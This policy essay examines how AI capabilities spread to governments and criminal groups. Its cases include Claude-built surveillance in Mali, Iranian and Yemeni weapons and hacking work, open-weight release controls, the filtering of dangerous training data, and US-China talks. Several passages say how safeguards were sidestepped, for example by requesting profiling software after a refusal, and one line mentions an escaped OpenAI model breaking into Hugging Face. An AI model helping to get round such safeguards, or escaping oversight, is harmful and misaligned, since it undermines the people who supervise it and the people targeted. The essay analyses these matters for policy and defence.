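A language model can write surveillance software and read the data that software collects, whereas a facial-recognition system needs cameras and usually a vendor. The clearest case is in Mali, where Anthropic found that one subscriber, probably an independent consultant, had used Claude to build most of a national monitoring system for the state intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three mobile networks. It can identify speakers by voice, flag people who use encryption, and write a dossier on any phone number on request.

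Anthropic closed the consultant's account, but the system keeps working because it runs on local models in Mali. The models' developers are unidentified, so the case can't be attributed to Chinese or American open weights. It shows that a state can use a closed model to build a system and an open one to run it, and that closing the account after the system is built may be too late.

In Iran, two linked security units used 16 Claude accounts. One claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year and used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets. The other built a browser add-on, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that harvested people's identities from social networks. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but often agreed to write the software to do it.

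Iran already had staff for this kind of work. At ten seconds a tweet, one analyst could read the whole collection in about 11 working weeks. The model saved the security service some labour but didn't give it a new power. Mali's system is a larger change, because Mali couldn't afford enough staff to write dossiers on 25 million numbers by hand.

The targets haven't changed much either. Anthropic's report, quoted in Al-Monitor's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026), says the operations targeted the same dissidents and communities abroad that these governments had pursued before. Iran's older surveillance tools also came from several suppliers. According to an investigation cited by Recorded Future, its security agencies have used FindFace, a Russian facial-recognition product, since 2019. They have also used Chinese cameras and internet-monitoring equipment.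 An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not have stopped the Russian sale.

### Military use

Governments and companies often claim that a weapon uses AI, and outsiders can seldom check. These are some of the better-documented cases from 2025 and 2026:

| Case | Technology and origin | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Shahed-type drone that Russia used in Ukraine | American Nvidia Jetson Orin module | Ukrainian intelligence examined a downed drone in June 2025 |
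| Drone swarm designed by a Russia-based team | Claude, plus a small language model on the drone | Code tested in simulation and loaded onto real circuit boards |
| Guided rocket built by a cell in northern Yemen | Claude, an open-source autopilot and a phone-class computer | One test firing, which apparently failed |
| Iranian tracking of US warships | Claude and public data | Targeting handbooks recovered from the account's activity |
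| Iranian use of tagged satellite images of US bases | Chinese company MizarVision | Possible, but unconfirmed |

The Nvidia module, a small computer for use inside machines, lets the drone recognise a target and steer towards it without satellite navigation, which makes jamming less effective. Controls on data-centre chips do little to prevent this, because a drone needs only one module. Nvidia would have sold such modules even if the United States and China had not been rivals.

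Planning may matter as much as the weapons. In April 2026 a Ukrainian air force officer said that Russia's use of AI to design new drone flight plans was one of the hardest changes to counter. Remler describes reports that the US military used Claude to help choose targets in Iran, where US forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Smaller states with the same model would still need satellites, aircraft and missiles. Most would have far too few weapons to strike all the targets it helped them choose.

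The Yemeni cell is an intermediate case. It worked in territory held by the Houthis, an armed movement that governs much of the north without wide recognition. Anthropic reports that the cell's members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing guidance code, another doing research and a third checking the code. They had plans for a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. They already had hardware and some expertise, so Claude replaced software engineers they would otherwise have had to recruit. After a test failed, they asked Claude why. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

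Iran's war with the United States and Israel, which began on 28 February 2026, was a chance to see whether AI made a large difference to a sanctioned state. Iranian commanders had advertised AI-guided missiles, drones and boats for years. Recorded Future found no independent confirmation that Iran used any of them in combat. It also found no public examination of a downed Iranian drone between February and June that identified AI parts. Iran did most of its damage with large numbers of cheap drones and missiles and by disrupting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, tactics it developed long before it had useful AI. Russia sent Iran drone components. It may also have sent AI-equipped drones, an inference based on what Russia had used in Ukraine.

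### Hacking and influence operations

Iranian hackers have used American closed models for ordinary parts of their work. Google reported that one group used its Gemini model to debug malicious software, research ways to attack systems and invent a believable persona from a target's biography. Another group's software had emojis in its internal error messages, which is rare in code written by people. The emojis are good evidence that a model wrote some of the code, but they don't show how much it helped. The security firm HarfangLab studied a campaign against Iranian activists and concluded that AI had sped up the work without making up for the attackers' shallow technical understanding.

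Overall, Recorded Future judges that AI sped up what Iran could already do but created no new capabilities. Speed can still be dangerous. The security firm CloudSEK says an attacker who starts with only a vague intention can now get a list of reachable American industrial devices with known default passwords in under five minutes. The real weakness, though, is the passwords, which the devices' owners could change.

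The largest change was in propaganda. Explosive Media, whose customers include the Iranian government, can make a two-minute animated video in about a day. Iranian diplomats' accounts drew nearly a billion views in 50 days, partly with AI-generated jokes about American leaders. Another campaign used 47 fake accounts to post invented American casualties and got 40 million views. These counts measure reach, not whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

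North Korea provides better evidence of a move to models that nobody supervises. In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians said that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had installed Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, programs that run downloaded models on the user's own computer. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026) adds that the group had set up a document-search system, which could let a model answer questions about stolen files. Genians found the tools and inferred from them what the group could do. North Koreans have also used closed models. Some got remote programming jobs under false pretences and relied on Claude to do the work, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Reports Real-World Criminal Use of Claude, Tightens Safeguards*.

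Iran's use of open models is still mostly inferred. The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* (2026) argues that what Iranians did with Claude indicates what they may be doing with open models, which no company monitors. This is reasonable, since Iran has the motive and the models are free. But the models named in the Iranian cases above are American and closed. If Iranian hackers could get enough help from Gemini and Claude, a Chinese release three months earlier would have added little. Such a release will add more as American companies get better at finding and banning these hackers.

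### Which of these cases are misuse?

It is better to judge a use of AI without naming the government, then ask whether the judgement would change if an ally were responsible. Otherwise, it is easy to call anything Iran does with AI misuse and anything a partner does modernisation.

Police in many democracies can get a suspect's phone records with a court order, and a model that summarised those records would be an ordinary tool. Mali's system is misuse because the developer removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes dossiers and set the system to keep the data indefinitely, and because the security services have a record of detaining journalists and opposition figures. The same facts would make it misuse in a country friendly to Washington.

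Iran's tracking of American warships counts as proliferation because it threatens US forces. But armed forces routinely gather intelligence on an enemy's ships, and the United States reportedly used the same company's model to choose targets in Iran. An American official has good reason to stop the tracking but need not call it an abuse. Profiling dissidents, by contrast, is an abuse whether or not it threatens the United States.

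Adding up every deal with an autocracy would measure sales rather than misuse. The deals that Beraja and colleagues counted include a German company supplying security equipment for a bridge in China and an Israeli company helping Brazilian police pursue drug smugglers. To estimate misuse, an analyst would also need to know what each system did, what legal limits applied, and what the government could have done without it.

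### Benefits and dependence

Most governments want AI for more ordinary reasons, such as processing applications faster, helping clinics with records and advice, and offering public services in citizens' own languages. Singapore's choice of Qwen and Uganda's language project show that this demand is real, but not how much people benefit. A fair assessment has to count these benefits even when they can't be quantified, because any measure that withholds a model from a security service may also withhold it from the same government's health ministry.

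Many governments also want independence from both Washington and Beijing, which is harder to get than the models. A ministry that runs Qwen on Nvidia chips relies on an American company for its next chips and a Chinese one for its next model. Neither supplier can take everything away, but a dispute with either can stop part of the system from improving. The safest position is to own the hardware, hold weights from several developers and employ people who can switch between them, but few small states have enough engineers to do this.

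Governments that download a model's weights can still depend on its developer in a subtler way. Remler argues that a Chinese model retains its developer's choices even when a foreign government runs it on its own computers. He cites tests in which CAISI asked several models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. Tested in Chinese, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 scored 25.7 per cent on a measure of how far the answers repeated Communist Party positions, up from 9.3 per cent for the January version. American models scored between 1.4 and 3.6 per cent. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that R1 also distorted facts about Estonia.

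This bias matters a lot for a school system or a foreign ministry and very little for a program that sorts tax forms. A government can retrain the weights to correct some of it, if it notices the problem and has the skill. The tests covered models from 2025, so officials should repeat them on whichever model they plan to use.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report on Chinese models in the United States, goes further and calls open-weight release a deliberate Chinese strategy to expand global dependence. It compares the models to Huawei's cheap network equipment, which cost American taxpayers billions of dollars to remove. The comparison is strongest for a government that uses Huawei's cloud or builds many applications around one supplier's tools. It is weaker for weights alone, because the Ugandan developer moved from Qwen to Google's Gemma without replacing any network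 equipment, and Beijing cannot switch off a copy that a ministry already holds.

American suppliers create dependence too, as Anthropic's foreign customers discovered in June.

### Does it make wars or crises likelier?

Cheaper drones and hacking tools could tempt a weak state to attack, or lead its neighbour to strike before the weak state gets stronger. Fake images could also lead a government to act on false information in a fast-moving crisis, or to ignore real evidence because it might be fake. On 1 March 2026, Iran claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln while an AI-generated video showed the ship on fire. People also dismissed real pictures of pro-government crowds in Tehran as AI-generated.

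AI could also make war less likely. Better analysis of satellite images might show that a feared attack isn't coming, and cheap defensive drones might deter an invasion by raising the attacker's expected losses. Whether AI raises or lowers the risk of war overall probably depends on the weapon and the two countries involved.

The events of 2026 don't settle the question. Iran used AI heavily during the war, but the war opened with American and Israeli air strikes, and most of Iran's military effect did not come from AI. War can also cause AI to spread. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* treats wars between smaller powers as one such cause, and Russia improved its drones as a result of the fighting in Ukraine. A simple correlation between having advanced AI and going to war would not separate AI's effect on war from war's effect on the spread of AI.

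As with biological attacks, it would take many years of data to tell whether AI had changed the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 pairs of hostile states each have a 2 per cent chance of a serious crisis in any year, and that AI raises it to 3 per cent. Over five years, the expected number of crises rises from two to three, and one extra crisis could easily be chance. Getting the capability three months sooner would add 0.05 expected crises (20 × 0.01 × 0.25), and getting it two years sooner would add 0.4. If AI mainly improves warning and defence, getting it sooner would instead reduce the expected number of crises.

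## Choosing measures that slow or soften the spread

A capability that reaches third parties three months early does more harm if nobody has prepared for it. Governments and companies can act before a developer publishes a model's weights, or while others host and run the published model. They can also act through talks between Washington and Beijing, or by protecting the computers that an attacker would target. Measures taken before release can affect every later user, but they need the developer's cooperation. Protecting the target computers works no matter who built the model, though someone has to pay for it at each hospital, bank and factory.

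### Testing before release

A test can do little by itself, as the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 shows. On 23 July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot published the weights four days later. The result gave Moonshot little reason to wait, because neither institute had any authority over a company in Beijing and K3's hacking skills were well below the frontier.

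Özcan and colleagues propose tying the degree of openness to demonstrated safety, so that a developer would publish a model only with credible evidence that its risks are manageable and would otherwise restrict access. They don't expect licences to be an adequate substitute, and cite reports that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition. The European Union's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, asks developers of general-purpose models to take safety measures before release. France's Mistral has reportedly signed up, which matters because it would be a leading alternative supplier if American and Chinese companies held back. Chinese scholars have proposed a tiered system that would go further by making a security assessment compulsory for frontier models.

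Testing takes staff and time that a small developer may not have, and a quick test can miss a great deal. Epoch AI's team spent more than $100,000 before it knew what GLM-5.3 could do to Firefox. OpenAI set a better example for open models with gpt-oss by testing a version it had deliberately trained for misuse. The best evidence that testing works would be a developer delaying or changing a release because of a test result. Later attacks that were no worse than the tests predicted would also be evidence.

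### Staged release

A developer can sell access to a model first and publish the weights later. Moonshot waited 11 days with K3 and 12 days with K3.1 Pro (23 October to 4 November 2026). During those periods, it could watch for misuse and close accounts, and defenders could use the models to look for flaws.

A twelve-day delay is too short to help defenders much. In Anthropic's study of Firefox, the median fix reached users 19 days after its code became public, and many businesses take months to install a fix. A 90-day delay would let a careful organisation find a flaw, repair it and install the repair before attackers could run the model privately.

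The delay hurts customers more than the developer, since nobody else can host the model in the meantime. A hospital that can't send patient data to an outside company has to wait, and everyone else pays the developer's price. The delay is also useless if a competitor publishes an equally capable model before it ends. A developer could show that its staged releases work by reporting which flaws defenders fixed and which accounts it closed before publication, and by postponing publication when fixes are late.

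### Removing dangerous training material

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves its dangerous knowledge in place, and a user can recover that knowledge by retraining the model. Removing dangerous material from the training data is meant to stop the model from learning it at all.

The strongest public evidence comes from small models and from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues reported training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation and did not noticeably harm other abilities. The models then resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, far more than models protected by other methods could withstand. But they could still use dangerous information given to them, for example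 through a search tool.

Retraining on 300 million tokens would not take much computing power for a determined attacker. At six operations per parameter per token, it takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly nine hours on one chip like those assumed for Qatar. Good text on biological weapons is scarcer, and an attacker has to find it before a model can learn from it.

Other work suggests that the method is promising but that its effect depends on how developers apply it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that filtering cut a model's above-chance score on a test of weapons knowledge by a third. In 2026, Rathi and Radford studied filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For their largest models, which were still small by current standards, filtering had the same effect as cutting the computation spent on learning medicine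 about 7,000-fold.

#### What Moonshot achieved with K3.1 Pro

Hacking ability has proved harder to remove. Moonshot noticed that K3.1 Pro's ability to find and exploit flaws kept rising during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced the rise to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and an algorithm rewards success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

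Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the removal. K3 had scored 33 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

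The removal therefore cancelled 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, about a sixth. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the scores would mean the chance of success on one attempt fell from about 54 to 43 per cent. An attacker could make up the difference with one or two more attempts. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so some may have become impossible for the model, but a criminal with a choice of targets would pick others.

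Several things may explain why the effect was so small. Moonshot's Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so whatever K3 had already learned about security stayed in the weights. Writing exploits also depends largely on programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Biology may be easier to separate from programming, because a model can program very well without any knowledge of viruses.

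Moonshot's justification is that it doesn't want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is a real limit, and few developers of open models have stated one, but it is relative to closed models, so the permitted level rises as they improve. It also equates a monitored closed model with an unmonitored open one.

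Maier points out that outsiders couldn't check Moonshot's internal comparison. Now that the weights are public, a testing institute could retrain K3.1 Pro on security tasks and measure how much it costs to restore the missing 9.5 points. If it costs only a few hundred dollars, the removal gave almost no protection against skilled attackers. Measuring what defenders lost would also be useful, because the same skills help a company find weaknesses in its own old software.

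### Controls on chips, hosting and customers

Khawam, writing for the legal publication Lawfare in September 2026, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is something that many users need and few suppliers provide. Published weights are no longer one, which leaves the hardware and the companies that rent it out.

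Controls on closed models can make open ones more attractive. The Biden administration's abandoned diffusion rule covered the weights of some advanced models but exempted published weights. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that this would encourage countries in the middle tier to turn to open models to avoid the controls. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models gave competitors a similar opening. An essay in Lawfare recounts that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day (other accounts give 16 June) and advertised borderless access. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. Both offered an alternative that Washington couldn't switch off, though neither could have built its model in the few days after the order.

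**Chips.** Chip controls mainly slow the developers of future models. They do little to stop the use of existing ones, because a group can run K3 on about 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or on eight newer chips with more memory, and controls designed for data centres won't detect so few. Chips also get past the controls. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* cites reports that smugglers took tens to hundreds of thousands of American AI chips to China in 2024. The White House science adviser has alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's restricted GB300s, according to The Decoder. Just Security, a law and policy journal, concludes that export controls may gain time but can't determine who leads in AI once models and methods spread openly.

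Slowing the spread may be enough if defenders use the extra time. But the controls also reduce American companies' sales and cause delays for customers in countries such as Brazil and Indonesia who have done nothing wrong. If the controls work, the gaps between strong Chinese releases should grow by more than ordinary release delays would explain. The delays of GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's next major model will be an early test.

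**Hosting.** Most people who use a very large open model get it through a company that runs it. These companies could monitor for attacks, keep records and close accounts, much as the developers of closed models do. They currently do this poorly. Epoch AI's team attacked Firefox with GLM-5.3 without triggering a safeguard at any provider.

A duty to monitor would mostly affect beginners and mid-skilled criminals who don't want to run their own servers. Skilled groups would move to their own hardware or to a host in another country. Honest users would lose some privacy, and hosts would wrongly flag some security researchers. Regulators could check the effect by repeating the Firefox attack through each large host every few months and publishing how many hosts noticed it.

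**Customers.** A cloud company can also check who is renting its chips. American rules already require this for some large customers, but a set of eight chips that can hold K3 rents for about $58 an hour, which is an ordinary expense for a small business. Checking the identity of everyone who spends that much would be expensive, and an attacker could easily evade the check with a front company. Keeping records that help police after an attack makes more sense than expecting staff to recognise an attacker beforehand.

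### Would banning Chinese models help?

After K3 appeared in July 2026, the Trump administration reportedly considered several measures against Chinese models. According to an article in Lawfare, these included an order making American companies liable for hosting the models, and the addition of Moonshot to the Entity List, which would require licences for American goods that the company imports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others responded with their letter against broad restrictions on open models.

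In a November report, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended narrower measures that would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and build up American open models. They cited companies that use Chinese models, including Airbnb and DoorDash, and warned that removing the models later could take years.

A ban works through people who obey it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 per cent of lawful users comply and 5 per cent of criminal groups do, perhaps because their usual host closes:

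| Users of Chinese models | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful organisations | 10,000 | 500 |
| Criminal groups | 100 | 95 |

The ban removes 9,500 users but only five attackers. It also takes a tool away from defenders. Hugging Face, for example, relied on GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by an escaped OpenAI model. Under a complete ban, it would have needed another open model that was good enough.

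Some bans can still be useful, because misuse by third parties isn't the only concern. A government may reasonably keep a model out of a power station if it can't rule out hidden faults, or out of a foreign ministry if the model's answers repeat Communist Party positions. The House chairs' proposal fits these concerns, so it should be judged by whether agencies avoid dependence and tampering, not by whether ransomware declines.

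A ban could reduce misuse indirectly by cutting Chinese developers' income. K3's licence requires large companies that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, so an American hosting ban could cost Moonshot money and slow its next model. But Moonshot could look for customers elsewhere, and might publish more to find them. Stopping Americans from downloading the weights would hurt Moonshot much less than a hosting ban, because a free download brings it no direct income.

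### American open models: replacement or addition?

Both the House chairs and the administration want American open models to compete with Chinese ones. The American AI Exports Program already excludes Chinese open-weight models from its packages. In ordinary business, American open models can replace Chinese technology, as happened when the Ugandan developer of Sunflower moved from Qwen to Google's Gemma.

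Misuse is different because an attacker can download every model and use whichever is best for the job, so the risk depends on the most capable one available. On 3 December 2026 that was K3.1 Pro by Raschka's general measure, 93 days behind the frontier. If Amazon's Ergo, which was further behind, took half of K3.1 Pro's customers, attackers would still have access to the same level of general capability. If Washington paid for an American open model only 60 days behind, attackers would get a given level of general capability 33 days sooner than they do now, even if the new model drove Moonshot out of the market.

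Promotion would reduce proliferation only if Chinese developers published less in response, or if users switched from models with weak safeguards to models trained without dangerous knowledge. Chinese developers could publish less, but so far they haven't. Getting users to switch would protect against careless use more than against attackers, who would keep their copies of the older models.

American officials could get most of the commercial benefit at a lower risk by supporting open models that are cheap, reliable and good in many languages, without supporting advances in hacking or biology beyond what is already downloadable. This resembles Moonshot's rule and has the same weakness, since the permitted level would keep rising. To tell whether the supported models were replacing Chinese ones or adding to the spread, analysts would need to track both the Chinese share of use and the lag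 of the best open model from any country. If the share fell and the lag stayed the same, the supported models would be replacing Chinese ones. If the lag shrank as well, the policy would be adding to the spread.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Limits covering both countries' developers would do more than either government can do alone. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time. The official statements contain much less about AI than some officials' remarks.

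| Summit | Official statements | Officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | China announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI | Bessent said the talks aimed to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors |
| Washington, September | Both sides announced a channel for AI-related incidents; China said an AI dialogue would follow in November | Not needed for the main commitment |
| Shenzhen, November | News reports described "minimum guardrails", with few details | Bessent said humans should be involved in military decisions that AI makes |

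The Beijing meeting bears most directly on third parties, but the commitment is weaker than it sounds. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the Chinese announcement gave no details of what the talks would cover. The aim of "halting proliferation" to non-state actors comes from Bessent. Trump told reporters only that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). The Wire China reports that American media had listed the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors among the planned topics, though neither side confirmed it.

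The September commitment is better documented because both governments published it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details. A channel for incidents could keep each government from mistaking a runaway AI agent or a criminal's attack for a deliberate act by the other. It would help only after something has gone wrong, unless the two sides also use it to warn each other about dangerous models before they are published.

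At Shenzhen on 19 November, the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). Bessent again gave the most specific account, saying that both presidents wanted a human involved before any major military operation. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), he also says that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Neither side has explained how the military understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

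None of these reported commitments limits what a company may publish. They are a reason to think the two governments can talk about AI while competing, although the governments had held no formal talks on it for the two years before May.

### Can shared fear support a limit on releases?

The Cold War superpowers colluded against the spread of nuclear weapons once each concluded that further spread would hurt it more than help it. A simple example shows what similar collusion on AI would require. Suppose each government gains 3 units of influence and revenue when its own companies publish a dangerous AI model, and loses 5 when criminals misuse one. Suppose also that the loss is the same whichever country's companies publish, and that a second release doesn't increase it.

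| | China publishes | China holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **US publishes** | Each gets −2 | US −2, China −5 |
| **US holds back** | US −5, China −2 | Each gets 0 |

Both governments do best if both hold back, and neither gains by breaking the agreement alone, since publishing would yield −2 and holding back yields 0. But a government that expects the other to publish should publish too. Fear of third parties therefore makes an agreement possible, but each side still needs confidence in the other. If publishing were worth 6 units to China instead of 3, China would publish regardless of what the United States did, and fear alone would not be enough to sustain an agreement.

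A limit on releasing open models would hurt China more than the United States, because China's leaders treat openness as a source of influence and the strongest American models are mostly closed. Washington would probably have to offer something in return, such as chips or access for Chinese defenders to the best closed models, but it tightened its chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen summit.

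The fear appears to be real on both sides. Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) reports that in October 2026 China proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates or alters malicious software. This is one of 14 technologies on a draft list that also includes AI models trained on Chinese "core data". The draft would also restrict tools that use AI to discover flaws, and it cites the danger to critical infrastructure and government systems. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro in November, when the draft was not yet law. It is unclear whether the final rules would cover a general model that also writes exploits well.

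Chinese scholars are interested in cooperation, within limits. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors a shared danger, but considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers narrow steps such as exchanges on safety testing. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, and says China would not accept risk assessments that the United States defines alone. These views suggest which proposals Beijing would quickly reject, though they are not government positions.

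A narrow rule between the two governments has the best chance of success. They could agree that developers won't publish weights above a stated level of hacking or biological ability until defenders have had access to an equivalent closed model for a set number of months. Inspectors would not have to search data centres, because a public release is visible to everyone within hours. The governments would have to agree on the tests for these abilities, and a private transfer of weights to an ally would be much harder to detect than a public release.

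Developers in other countries limit what a US–China rule delaying releases could achieve. If the French developer Mistral is seven months behind, a one-year delay would lose much of its effect after seven months unless France joined. The rule would be working if a company in the US or China postponed a release because of it, even though the delay put the company at a disadvantage. Another summit statement would be much weaker evidence that the rule was working.

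### Preparing defenders

#### Early access to closed models

Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start of about five months. That was enough time for nearly eight rounds of fixes at Firefox's median of 19 days, but only one for a business that needs three months to install an update.

Deciding how many defenders to include is hard. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1 per cent chance of letting an attacker use its account during the head start. The chance of at least one such failure is about 10 per cent with 100 organisations and 63 per cent with 1,000. But leaving out organisations such as small software projects and foreign hospitals is also risky, because they often can't afford to hire experts. Wider access is less dangerous than an early release of weights, because the developer can shut a misused account.

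Governments can also cut a programme short. American restrictions on Mythos ended the European Union's access within days. Any agreement on access for allies should therefore hold even if US policy changes, perhaps by requiring notice before a cut-off.

Glasswing's value depends on how many machines get the fixes before attackers get a similar model. If, by then, software makers have fixed 60 per cent of the flaws Glasswing's participants found, and 70 per cent of affected machines have installed the fixes, the average flaw is closed on only 42 per cent of affected machines. These percentages are hypothetical, and the real ones would be the best single test of whether the programme works.

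#### Faster patching

Faster patching helps whether the attacker's model is Chinese, American or French. If a program gets a security update every week and attackers need one day to turn each update into an exploit, an owner who installs each update after 11 days is always exposed, because the next exploit arrives before the previous hole is closed. An owner who installs each update after three days is exposed for two days in every seven, or about 104 days a year.

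That saves the owner 261 days of exposure every year. Delaying the attackers' model by three months would save about 90 days, and only once. The comparison assumes that attackers build an exploit for every update, which they won't for most programs. It still suggests that money spent on quicker updates could do more against cybercrime than a much larger effort to delay open models.

Updating quickly can also be risky, because an untested update may stop a hospital's systems. Many old devices will never receive an update, so their owners have to disconnect or replace them, and small organisations will often need public money to do it. Insurers and regulators could measure progress by how many days it takes for a fix to reach 90 per cent of machines after it becomes available. They could report hospitals and utilities separately, so that fast updates at well-run technology companies don't hide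 delays there.

Delay is more useful against biological threats than against computer crime, because biological defences take years to improve. Dangerous biological knowledge also seems easier to remove from training data than hacking skill. If a government can win only one concession from open-model developers, it should probably ask them to filter out that knowledge from the start of training, with independent tests of whether retraining can restore it.
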